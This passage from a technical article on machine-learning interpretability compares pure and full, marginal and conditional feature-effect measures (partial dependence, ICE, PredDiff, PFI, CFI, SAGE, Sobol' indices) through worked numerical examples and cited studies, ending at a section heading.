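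An analyst can define pure and full effects from these terms by letting v(S) be the sum of f_T(x) over all subsets T of S. The pure effect is then the feature's own main effect, and the full effect adds its interactions. In the model x1 + x2, both effects of X1 are x1, as under marginal masking, but the definition uses only inputs that can occur. The drawback is that v(S) is no longer the average prediction given the known features, so these effects do not measure how well someone could predict the output from those features.

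The new rule also makes the size of an interaction depend on the correlation. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, analyse the model x1 + x1·x2 with standard normal features. When the features are independent, X2 has no main effect. At a correlation of ρ, it has the main effect

ρ·(x2² − 1)/(1 + ρ²),

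and X1 gains a matching term. This happens because x1·x2 is close to the average of x1² and x2² when x1 and x2 are nearly equal, and each square depends on only one feature. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the remaining interaction is only about 8% of what it would be for independent features. It vanishes as the correlation approaches 1. That is a fair description of the model on existing data, but it understates how the model would behave if the link between the features broke.

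### Computing the new terms

These decompositions long had little practical use because their terms were hard to calculate. Bénard's algorithm estimates the terms from a sample of data, but only for models made of decision trees. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit construction for any model with continuous features. The method builds each term from products of standard polynomials that average to zero over a feature's range, divided by the probability density of the features involved. Averaging such a term over the data cancels the density and leaves only the polynomials, so the average is zero, as the rule requires. One can then compute the decomposition by regressing the model's predictions on these building blocks.

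Ferrere and colleagues tested a simple version on six data sets, with neural networks, boosted trees and two kinds of additive model. Main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced more than 80% of the variance in the predictions in every case. Terms involving only one or two features could therefore describe most of these models' behaviour, but this does not show that the terms were estimated correctly. The researchers do not yet have a theory of how errors in estimating the densities affect the results.

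The decomposition itself also has two problems, which Owen (2016) points out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. It is not available for every function and distribution, and it can give a feature negative importance. The standard proof requires every combination of values within a box to have a density above some positive minimum, a condition that normal distributions do not satisfy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the terms for the normal features above can be checked directly.

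Negative importance is harder to avoid. Suppose F(x) = x1 − 0.5·x2, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. A common way to divide the variance is to take the covariance of each term with the prediction, which gives X1 133% of the variance and X2 −33%. These shares are hard to interpret, even though the terms are sensible.

When some combinations of values never occur, the decomposition may not be unique. Ferrere and colleagues, in their work on categorical features, give the example of two yes-or-no features that are always equal. An analyst can assign the whole signal to X1 or to X2, and the predictions are the same on every possible input. They argue that this ambiguity comes from the data and affects any decomposition of this kind. Conditional pure and full effects avoid the arbitrary choice. Both features have a pure effect that accounts for all of the variance and a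 full effect of zero.

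## What do the four measures say about a single prediction?

To explain one prediction, an analyst takes the masked model's output for that input as the value function. Let X_−i stand for all the features except i. The four local measures of feature i at an input x are then:

- **Pure marginal:** E[F(x_i, X_−i)] − E[F(X)]
- **Full marginal:** F(x) − E[F(X_i, x_−i)]
- **Pure conditional:** E[F(X) | X_i = x_i] − E[F(X)]
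- **Full conditional:** F(x) − E[F(X) | X_−i = x_−i]

Both pure effects measure a change from the average prediction, and both full effects measure a change to the actual prediction. All four are in the same units as the prediction.

In the small example, the model is F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3, and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8. At the input where all three features equal 1, the prediction is 3 and the average prediction is 0. The measures give these values:

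| Feature | Pure marginal | Full marginal | Pure conditional | Full conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Pure marginal effect: the partial dependence plot

To find the pure marginal effect of X1, the analyst sets x1 to 1 in every row and leaves the other columns unchanged. Each prediction becomes 2 + X3, which averages 2. Setting x3 to 1 in every row gives predictions of 3·X1, which average 0. Changing x2 has no effect on any prediction.

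The effect of 2 means that the average prediction would rise by 2 if every case had x1 = 1. It is also the height of the partial dependence plot for X1 at that value, since the average prediction is 0. The plot for X1 is the line 2·x1, and the plot for X3 is a flat line at 0.

A feature can have an effect of zero because its value happens to produce an average result. Fumagalli and colleagues use the model 2·x1 + x2² + x3³ with standard normal features as an example. At x2 = 1, the pure marginal effect of X2 is 0 because 1² is the average of X2². At x2 = 2, the effect is 3.

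### Full marginal effect: the ICE curve

To compute the full marginal effect, the analyst redraws one feature from the whole data set and keeps the case's other values. With x3 fixed at 1, redrawing X1 gives predictions of 3·X1, which average 0, so the effect of X1 is 3 − 0 = 3. Redrawing X3 gives predictions of 2 + X3, which average 2, so the effect of X3 is 3 − 2 = 1. An effect of 3 for X1 means that giving this case the X1 value of a randomly chosen case would lower its prediction by 3 on average.

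For this case, the ICE curve for X1 is the line 3·x1, which equals 3 at the actual value and averages 0 over the data.

The partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves for all cases, so X3 can have a flat plot and still affect this prediction. The ICE curve for X3 is 2 + x3 when x1 is 1 and −2 − x3 when x1 is −1. The rising and falling curves cancel in the average. If all the ICE curves for a feature are parallel, they don't cancel, and the feature's pure and full marginal effects are equal.

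Redrawing X1 without regard to x2 produces some very unlikely inputs. About 2% of the draws are below −2, but among real cases where x2 is 1, only one or two in a million have such a low x1. Extrapolating to these inputs does no harm here because the model's formula is correct everywhere.

### Pure conditional effect: the M plot

For the pure conditional effect, the analyst averages the predictions over only the cases that share the feature's value. Among cases where x1 is 1, X3 averages 0 and the average prediction is 2. Among cases where x2 is 1, the average prediction is the 1.6 found earlier. Among cases where x3 is 1, positive and negative values of X1 cancel out, so the average prediction is 0.

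The effect of 1.6 for X2 means that someone who learns only that x2 is 1 should raise their estimate of the prediction from 0 to 1.6, although the model does not use x2.

The M plot shows these averages across the feature's range. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) describes such a curve as a regression on one feature. In its example, the curve closely followed the average observed outcome at each value of the feature. A partial dependence plot may not do this when features are correlated. An M plot can therefore summarize the data well if the model is accurate.

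The pure conditional effect, which the M plot shows, is a less reliable guide to the shape of the model than the pure marginal effect. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, the model is 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where X3 is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and X4 is normally distributed around X3 with variance 1. The pure marginal effect of X4 is the straight line 2·x4. The pure conditional effect adds the average of X3 given x4, which is tanh(x4), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The M plot therefore bends, although the model is linear in x4.

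### Full conditional effect: PredDiff

The full conditional effect of a feature is the prediction minus the model's average output given the values of the other features. When x2 and x3 are both 1, X1 averages 0.8, so the model's output averages 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The prediction at x1 = 1 is 3, so the effect of X1 is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. X3 is independent of the other features, so its effect is 1, as under marginal masking.

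For any input, the full conditional effect of X1 is

(2 + x3)·(x1 − 0.8·x2).

The second factor is the difference between x1 and its expected value given x2. If x2 were −1 instead of 1, the prediction would still be 3, but the effect of X1 would be 3 × 1.8 = 5.4, more than its full marginal effect of 3. Correlation therefore shrinks the effect when the features agree and can enlarge it when they disagree.

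At the original input, the effect is 3·(1 − ρ) for a correlation of ρ, so it shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) observed the same trend in a simulation with correlated features in *PredDiff*. They regard it as a sign of reliability, because a feature cannot get a high score just by being correlated with a feature that the model uses. The drawback is that two perfectly correlated features both get zero, even if the model depends on nothing else.

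Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced this measure in 2008 for classifiers, models that give a probability for each class. Their definition used the conditional distribution of the hidden feature. Because that distribution is hard to model when there are many features, they drew the feature from its overall distribution instead, so in practice they computed the full marginal effect. SHAP later used the same substitution.

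Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, brought the calculation for images closer to the definition. They hid one square patch at a time, usually 10 pixels wide, and replaced it with pixels sampled to fit a surrounding square 14 pixels wide. A pixel then scores highly only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling also gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Conditional sampling produced maps more concentrated on the object.

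Zintgraf and colleagues judged these maps by eye on images they had selected, so the comparison does not show that the scores were correct. The redrawn patches were also approximate, because they came from a normal distribution that depended only on the pixels immediately around the patch.

PredDiff scores for classifiers usually compare logarithms instead of probabilities. Zintgraf and colleagues used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose hiding a feature lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.5 for one image and from 0.99 to 0.9 for another. The differences in probability are 0.40 and 0.09, but the differences in log-odds (to base 2) are 3.2 and 3.5. The choice of scale can therefore reverse a comparison between two images, though it preserves the order of features within one image, from most positive to most negative, because all the differences start from the same prediction.

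Blücher and colleagues argue for using the logarithm of the probability. If two features are independent within each class, the evidence they provide multiplies, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Under suitable sampling, the features' interaction score is then zero, as it should be. Blücher and colleagues show that this fails for raw probabilities and for log-odds.

### A simulation with increasing correlation

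The earlier example with four standard normal features comes from a simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues. The model, which does not use X4, was

F(x) = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

The researchers set the correlation between every pair of features to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted a linear regression that included the correct product terms to 10,000 cases, and explained its prediction for the input where all four features equal 1. They repeated this 30 times. The regression explained more than 99% of the variation in test data, so its effects should be close to the exact values for the formula:

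| Measure | Correlation | X1 and X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure marginal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pure marginal | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pure marginal | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Full marginal | any | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Pure conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pure conditional | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Pure conditional | 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Full conditional | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Full conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
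| Full conditional | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the conditional effects move in opposite directions. At a correlation of 0.9, the prediction of 8 is 7.1 above the average, and any one feature, including X4, can account for about 90% of that difference. But when three of the features are already known, the fourth adds almost nothing.

The marginal effects hardly change, except that the pure marginal effect of X3 rises from 2 to 2.9. This happens because X1 and X2 are hidden together and keep their correlation with each other. Their product then averages 0.9 instead of 0, and so does the term x1·x2·x3 when x3 is 1.

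These conditions favour conditional masking more than most real problems would. The researchers drew hidden values from the true conditional distributions, which they knew because they had generated the data. The chosen input is also typical when correlation is high, because all its features agree. The full conditional effects would be larger for an input whose features disagreed.

### The word "but" in a film review

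In the film-review experiment described earlier, Fumagalli and colleagues used a language model whose scores run from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" scored 0.81. When a placeholder replaced every word, the score was 0.54, so the model gave a positive score even without the sentence's words.

The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive full effect. The researchers also found strong positive interactions between "but" and "bad" and between "but" and "enjoyable", which is consistent with the change of sign.

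The word "acting" also had a negative pure effect, which they suggest may indicate a bias in the model. The placeholders could instead be the cause. The score starts at 0.54, so even a neutral word could lower it by making the input look less like an empty review.

This experiment filled the gaps with placeholders, which is baseline masking, so its numbers are not examples of any of the four measures above. Marginal masking would have filled the gaps with words from other reviews, and conditional masking with words that fit the rest of the sentence. The reversal of sign shows that the model's response to "but" depends on the other words, but the size of the reversal could differ under marginal or conditional masking.

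### Reporting both effects for every prediction

Either the pure or the full effect is easy to misread without the other. A standard example is a model that outputs 1 if at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so both full effects are zero. Critics have used this example to argue against PredDiff, since the output seems to depend on neither feature. Blücher and colleagues reply that the analyst should also hide both features together, which lowers the average output from 1 to 0.75. The pure effects also show this dependence, since each is 0.25.

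Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, describes a method that reports both effects for each feature. It calls the pure effect "standalone" and the full effect "in-context", and it uses marginal masking by default. For each feature, it combines the case with a randomly chosen training row and runs the model on four inputs:

- the case itself
- the case with the feature's value taken from the training row
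- the training row with the feature's value taken from the case
- the training row itself

Averaging the outputs over 100 or more rows gives the values of the four sets of known features that pure and full effects require. The method then gives each feature one of six labels:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects are negligible |
| Standalone | The two effects are about equal |
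| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger |
| Reversed | The effects have opposite signs |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features make up for at least half of the loss |
| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up for it |

In the small example, X1 can get four of these labels. When x1 is 1, its standalone effect is always 2 and its in-context effect is 2 + x3. The label is "standalone" if x3 is 0, "amplified" if x3 is 1, "gated" if x3 is −2 and "reversed" if x3 is −3.

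The standalone and in-context effects cannot distinguish a redundant feature from a gated one. In the example where either feature is sufficient and both are 1, X1 has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. It has the same two effects in a model that requires both features to be 1, when x1 is 1 but x2 is 0. To separate these cases, the method also measures how much the other features change the average output when X1 is hidden. This change is +0.25 in the first model, where X2 makes X1 redundant, and −0.25 in the second, where X2 prevents X1 from having any effect.

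Oh applied the method to a random forest that predicted medical insurance charges. Smoking had a standalone effect of about $18,800. The other features added about $7,200 for smokers with a body mass index of at least 30 and subtracted about $8,800 for other smokers. The full effect was therefore roughly $26,000 for the first group and $10,000 for the second, although the first figure is based on only seven people. In an earlier version of the method, smoking had almost no standalone effect. Oh traced this to a rule that credited a feature only if it could match the full model's accuracy by itself.

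As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and compared the change in the prediction with the in-context effect. The correlation was 0.96, but this is weak evidence because the two numbers were almost certain to correlate strongly. For a yes-or-no feature, the in-context effect is the change from switching the value, multiplied by the share of training rows that have the other value.

Tests on artificial functions were more informative. When Oh defined the correct label from the logic of the function, the method found it in 86–88% of cases on fitted models. It was nearly always right about amplified, reversed and standalone effects, but only about 75% accurate for redundant and gated ones. The labels also depend on the threshold below which the user ignores an effect. At the default threshold, 95% of the labels for fitted models matched those for the true function, but at one-tenth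 of that threshold, only 60–70% did.

On four real data sets, about half of the pairs of features with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels, so the labels add information beyond the Shapley values. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand or predict a model's behaviour.

The label "redundant" refers to how the model combines its inputs, not to correlation in the data. When Oh made X2 a near-copy of X1, the fitted models relied mainly on one of the two, and for one type of boosted-tree model, X2 was labelled "inactive" in 72% of cases. Under marginal masking, that label describes the model accurately. Finding out whether X2 carries the same information as X1 would require conditional masking.

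## What changes when influence is measured by prediction error?

A local effect shows how far a feature moves a prediction, but not whether the prediction gets closer to the truth. Risk-based measures do show this, because their value function is the negative expected loss of the masked model:

v(S) = −E[L(Y, F_S(X))].

Here L is the loss, and the average is over all cases. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) built SAGE on a value function of this kind in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They added a constant that makes the value 0 when every feature is hidden. The constant does not change the difference between two values.

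### The four risk-based measures

Let R(S) be the expected loss of the masked model when it has the features in S. Then

pure effect = R(none) − R(i)

full effect = R(all but i) − R(all).

The pure effect is how much prediction error falls when the model gains a feature, and the full effect is how much it rises when the model loses one. Combining these two effects with marginal and conditional masking gives four risk-based measures. The two single-feature SAGE value functions measure pure effects, while PFI and CFI approximately measure full effects.

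In the small example, the model is F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is the prediction plus noise. With squared loss, the noise adds the same amount to every R(S), so it cancels out. The errors needed for X1, leaving out the noise, are:

| Known features | Error, marginal masking | Error, conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |
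| X2 and X3 | 5 | 1.8 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

With no features, the masked model always predicts 0, and its error is the variance of the unmasked model's predictions, 4 + 1 = 5. With X1 alone, it predicts 2·x1, and its error is the variance of the missing term x1·x3, which is 1. With X2 and X3, marginal masking again predicts 0, because it averages X1 to 0 whatever x2 is, so the error is still 5. Conditional masking predicts 0.8·x2·(2 + x3), which differs from the true value by (2 + x3)·(x1 − 0.8·x2). The mean square of this difference is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8.

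The same steps for the other features give all twelve effects:

| Feature | Pure marginal | Full marginal | Pure conditional | Full conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knows only x2 can predict 1.6·x2, which lowers the error by 1.6² = 2.56. Knowing only x3 does not lower the error, but adding it to the other two features removes the remaining error of 1.

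Each number in this table is the corresponding local effect, squared and averaged over all cases. For example, the full conditional local effect of X1 was (2 + x3)·(x1 − 0.8·x2), which is the miss calculated above. With squared loss and the best possible model, this equality holds for every measure except the pure marginal one, which can be negative, as an example below shows. If the model makes avoidable mistakes, the equality isn't guaranteed for any of the four measures.

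Dividing a feature's full conditional effect by the variance of the outcome gives the drop in the share of variation explained when that feature is masked. If the noise has a variance of 1, the outcome has a variance of 6 and the model explains 5/6 of it, or 83%. With X1 masked, the model explains 53%. The difference of 30 percentage points is the full conditional effect of X1, 1.8, divided by 6.

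The correlation lowers X1's full conditional effect from 5 to 1.8. Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman regard this kind of drop as a distortion. For squared loss, they propose dividing the effect by the variance that the feature has left once the others are known. For X1 this gives 1.8/0.36 = 5, which here equals the full marginal effect. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, reply that whether the drop is a distortion depends on the question. In a model of house prices, for example, floor area and number of rooms overlap, and someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other should want the overlap discounted.

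### Why PFI and CFI are larger than the full effects

Fumagalli et al. and Herbinger et al. both classify PFI and CFI as full effects. This is correct about which features stay visible, but the values of PFI and CFI differ from the full effect because they average losses, while the full effect averages predictions.

For squared loss, the gap has an exact formula. Take one case with outcome y, and let P be the model's prediction after the analyst redraws feature i. P varies with the redrawn value, and its average is the masked model's output, F_−i(x). The average squared distance between a varying number and a fixed one is the squared distance from its mean plus its variance, so

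E[(y − P)²] = (y − F_−i(x))² + Var(P).

Averaging over all cases and subtracting the model's ordinary error gives

PFI = full marginal effect + E[Var(P)].

The same steps give CFI = full conditional effect + E[Var(P)], where the redrawn values now come from the feature's distribution given the other features. Both formulas hold no matter how good the model is.

In the example, redrawing X1 from the whole data set gives predictions of (2 + x3)·X1. Their variance is (2 + x3)², which averages 5, so the PFI of X1 is 5 + 5 = 10. Redrawing X1 given x2 leaves 0.36 of its variance, so the added term is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 and the CFI is 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6.

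| Feature | Full marginal | PFI | Full conditional | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 5 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

PFI and CFI are exactly twice the full effects here, but not in general. CFI is twice the full effect when the model's errors, Y − F(X), are uncorrelated with F(X) − F_−i(X), the part of the prediction that can't be recovered from the other features. The best possible model under squared loss, which predicts the average outcome given the features, always meets this condition.

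A feature's PFI is twice its full marginal effect if the model is perfect and the feature is either independent of the others or enters the model as a separate term. X1 is correlated with X2, but the model combines X1 only with X3, which is independent of X1, so the factor is still two. For the perfect model F(x) = x1·x2 with the same correlation of 0.8, however, the full marginal effect of X1 is 2.28 and its PFI is 3.28, a factor of about 1.4.

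PFI and the full marginal effect rank features in the same order if the factor between them is the same for every feature, but can rank them differently if it varies.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, studied what PFI measures when the forest has unlimited training data. They split the result into three parts, one of which grows with the dependence between features. For X1 in the small example, at a correlation of ρ, the parts are:

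- 5·(1 − ρ²), the full conditional effect
- 5, the variance over redrawn values
- 5·ρ², the average squared gap between the conditional and marginal masked models

At a correlation of 0.8 these are 1.8, 5 and 3.2. The total is 10 at any correlation, because the gap between the masked models grows by as much as the full conditional effect shrinks. Bénard and colleagues conclude that PFI measures the wrong quantity when features are dependent. This is a fair objection if the analyst wants to know what a feature adds to the others. But half of PFI still gives the full marginal effect of 5, which measures how much this model relies on the X1 input.

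### Averaging predictions or averaging losses

An analyst can close the gap by redrawing the feature several times for each case and averaging the predictions before computing the loss. With K draws, the added variance shrinks to 1/K of its size. Under conditional masking, X1 would score 3.6 with one draw, 1.98 with ten and about 1.82 with a hundred. For a perfect model, Reyero Lobo and colleagues correct the score by multiplying it by K/(K + 1), which recovers 1.8 for any number of draws. Analysts more often repeat the shuffling and average the losses, which makes the estimate steadier, but it converges to 3.6.

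Some software averages predictions without presenting this as a different measure. Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of permutation importance in popular random forest packages, not all of which measure the same thing. The Python library scikit-learn shuffles a feature once for the whole forest. One option in the R package randomForestSRC shuffles it separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. With many trees, each case gets many redrawn values, so the result approaches the full marginal effect. For a forest that had learned the small example perfectly, scikit-learn would give X1 an importance of about 10, and the randomForestSRC option would give it about 5.

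The gap can be much larger with other losses. Ewald and colleagues describe a model with two independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and the model predicts it correctly with certainty. They use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. After X1 is shuffled, the model is certain of the wrong answer half the time, so the average loss and the PFI are both infinite. The masked model averages the two predictions to a probability of 1/2, so its loss, and therefore the full marginal effect of X1, is log 2, or about 0.69. The pure effect of X1 is 0, because the average prediction is 1/2 whether or not x1 is known.

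Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, so the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions. With convex losses, PFI and CFI are never smaller than the corresponding full effects.

Covert and colleagues show that, for cross-entropy and a perfect model, the conditional pure effect is the mutual information between the feature and the outcome, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The conditional full effect is the reduction for someone who already knows the other features. The 0.69 above equals one bit.

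### When hiding a feature improves the predictions

A model can use a feature unrelated to the outcome, for instance because it fitted noise in the training data. Suppose a model contains the term c·z, where z has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the outcome and of every other feature. The term adds c² to the expected squared error. Hiding z replaces the term with its average of 0 and removes that error, so the full risk-based effect is −c². The pure effect is also −c², since z has no interactions.

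The PFI of z is 0. The shuffled values are as unrelated to the outcome as the original ones, so the error is c² too high both before and after shuffling. CFI is 0 for the same reason. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, in estimation, the model's excess error cancels out of PFI and CFI because they use the same model on both sides of the comparison.

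If the term were 0.5·z, the risk-based full effect would be −0.25 and the PFI would be 0. The variance-based effect would be 0.25, because the term makes the predictions vary. The negative risk-based effect shows that this model would predict better with the feature averaged out, which PFI does not show.

More often, a model uses a relevant feature too strongly or too weakly. Suppose that z raises the outcome with a slope of 1 and the model gives it a slope of b. If z is independent of the other features and has no interactions, its full effect is 2b − b², its PFI is 2b and its variance-based effect is b²:

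| Slope in the model | Full risk-based effect | PFI | Variance-based effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 9 |

The full effect is highest when the slope is correct. At a slope of 2, the model predicts no better with the feature than without it, yet the PFI is twice what it is at the correct slope. PFI keeps rising because shuffling the feature adds more error when the slope is larger, even if the slope is already too large. A high PFI therefore shows that the model's error depends on the feature keeping its real values, but it doesn't prove that the feature improves the predictions.

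Correlated features can produce negative values in another way. In the earlier model F(x) = x1 − x2, where two identical features cancel out, X1 had a PFI of 2. Its full marginal effect is 1, and its pure marginal effect is −1 because revealing x1 while x2 stays hidden also breaks the cancellation and raises the error by 1.

Ewald and colleagues found this pattern in a model trained on simulated data. They generated 10,000 cases in which X2 was a near-copy of X1 and neither was related to the outcome. A linear model that included products of pairs of features explained 99.7% of the variation in test data, but it contained the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. Both features had a positive PFI and a negative pure marginal effect. On their own, these two terms would give each feature a pure effect of about −0.13, a full effect of 0.13 and a PFI of 0.26. The model was still accurate because the terms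 nearly cancel when X1 and X2 are almost equal, as they were in the data.

The pure marginal effect can be negative even for a perfect model. With F(x) = x1·x2 and a correlation of 0.8, making x1 known shifts the masked model's prediction from 0.8 to 0 for every case, as before, which raises the error by 0.8² = 0.64. The pure marginal effect of X1 is therefore −0.64, even though knowing x1 helps to predict the outcome. Under conditional masking, the effect is 1.28.

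### Variance-based measures and Sobol' indices

Variance-based measures use the variance of the masked model's output as their value function. They belong to sensitivity analysis, in which engineers and statisticians study how uncertain inputs make a computer model's output uncertain. These problems often have no separate true outcome, because the object of study is the model's output.

The standard measures are the Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For feature i, they are

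first-order index = Var(E[F(X) | X_i]) / Var(F(X))

total index = E[Var(F(X) | X_−i)] / Var(F(X)).

The first-order index is the pure conditional effect as a share of the total variance. The total index is the full conditional effect as a share of the total variance, since the variance left over once the other features are known equals the total variance minus the variance of the masked model. In the small example, the indices are:

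| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 80% | 36% |
| X2 | 51% | 0% |
| X3 | 0% | 20% |

Multiplying these shares by 5 gives the conditional risk-based effects from before (with 51.2% before rounding for X2). The marginal effects match too.

Herbinger and colleagues found a feature with a small pure effect and a larger full one in a boosted-tree model of hourly bicycle rentals, using variance-based effects with marginal masking. Whether a day was a working day mattered only through interactions. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the type of day changed the effect of the hour much more than it changed average rentals. Similarly, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect in a model of California house prices but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

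### When variance and risk agree

With squared loss and conditional masking, a short calculation connects the two kinds of measure. If the model's average prediction equals the average outcome or not, making the features in S known lowers the error by

Var(F_S(X)) + 2·Cov(Y − F(X), F_S(X)).

The first term is the variance-based value, and the second depends on the model's errors. For the noise term c·z, the variance is c² and the covariance is −c², which gives c² − 2c² = −c², as before.

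The two kinds of measure agree when the covariance is zero for every set of features. This is true of any model that predicts the average outcome given the features, because its errors are uncorrelated with every function of the features. Under the formula, the measures can also agree for other models, although Covert and colleagues describe this as the only case. For example, suppose the features are normally distributed and the true relationship is curved. The best-fitting straight-line model misses the curve, but its errors are uncorrelated with every feature and its masked models are also straight lines, so the covariance is zero and the measures agree.

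Covert and colleagues also describe variance-based measures as what one gets from risk-based measures by treating the model's own predictions as the true outcomes. A useless term in the model then counts as real signal, because the predictions include it. Variance-based measures need no recorded outcomes, so the analyst can compute them on any sample of inputs.

Marginal masking can separate the measures even when the model is perfect. For F(x) = x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.8, the effects of X1 are:

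| Measure | Risk-based | Variance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Pure marginal | −0.64 | 0 |
| Full marginal | 2.28 | 1.64 |
| Pure conditional | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Full conditional | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The marginal masked model predicts 0 for every case when only one feature is known. Any constant prediction has zero variance, but predicting 0 instead of 0.8 adds 0.64 to the squared error, which accounts for the whole difference in both marginal rows.

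Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the distinction between variance-based and loss-based measures artificial. They show that, for a perfect model and squared loss, the total Sobol' index before division by the total variance equals the full conditional risk-based effect and half of CFI. Refitting the model without the feature gives the same quantity. They treat importance as a property of the data and a trained model as a means of estimating it, so they count the model's mistakes as estimation error. But for an analyst explaining one fitted model, those mistakes are part of what the measures describe.

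## Which measures can show whether a model uses a feature?

A model uses a feature if changing that feature alone can change the output. A feature that never has this effect is functionally irrelevant:

F(x) = F(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in feature i.

Feature i is functionally irrelevant if one can write F without it. This definition does not involve the true outcome or how often each input occurs. In the small example, F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3, only X2 is functionally irrelevant.

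An analyst who cannot see the formula has to infer this from measures of influence. She needs to know whether a measure is always zero for a feature that the model ignores, and whether a zero at every input proves that the model ignores the feature. For exact values of the local measures, the answers are:

| Measure | Always zero if F ignores the feature? | Does zero at every input prove that F ignores it? |
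|---|---|---|
| Pure marginal | Yes | No, because interactions can cancel out |
| Full marginal | Yes | Yes, over the range of values tested |
| Pure conditional | No | No |
| Full conditional | Yes | Only if the feature can still take all its values once the others are known |

A non-zero pure marginal, full marginal or full conditional effect at a single input is enough to prove that the model uses the feature, but it is harder to prove that the model ignores it.

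### Full marginal effects of zero

Suppose the full marginal effect of feature i is zero at every combination of feature values in some range. Then, throughout that range,

F(x) = E[F(X_i, x_−i)].

The right-hand side averages over feature i, so it does not depend on x_i. The left-hand side therefore cannot depend on x_i either, and the feature is irrelevant within that range. The proof covers only that range. For example, if a model treats ages above 100 differently, an analyst who tests only ages from 18 to 90 will not detect this.

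A zero at one input proves much less. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss a small decision tree with these predictions:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the full marginal effect of X2 is 0, because the prediction is 1 whatever x2 is. Létoffé and colleagues call X2 irrelevant to this prediction, since x1 = 1 alone guarantees it. But the model does use X2, because when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, the effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

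A feature's measured effect can be zero at one input even when changing the feature would change that prediction. In the small example, the full marginal effect of X1 is 0 when x1 is 0, because 0 is X1's average value, but raising x1 to 1 would change the prediction by 2 + x3. An ICE curve distinguishes this case from the tree example, since it slopes for X1 here but is flat for X2 in the tree.

Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature moves slightly, can mislead in a similar way. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, computed them for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The gradients were close to zero for the images of the digit 0 that the network classified most confidently, because at that level of confidence small changes to a pixel hardly affected the output. Adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real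 one produced large values for the same images.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader limit for SHAP and similar methods. Without strong assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, one cannot conclude that seeing the scores for an input helps people predict better than random guessing how the model would respond to changes in that input.

### Why testing every observed case is not enough

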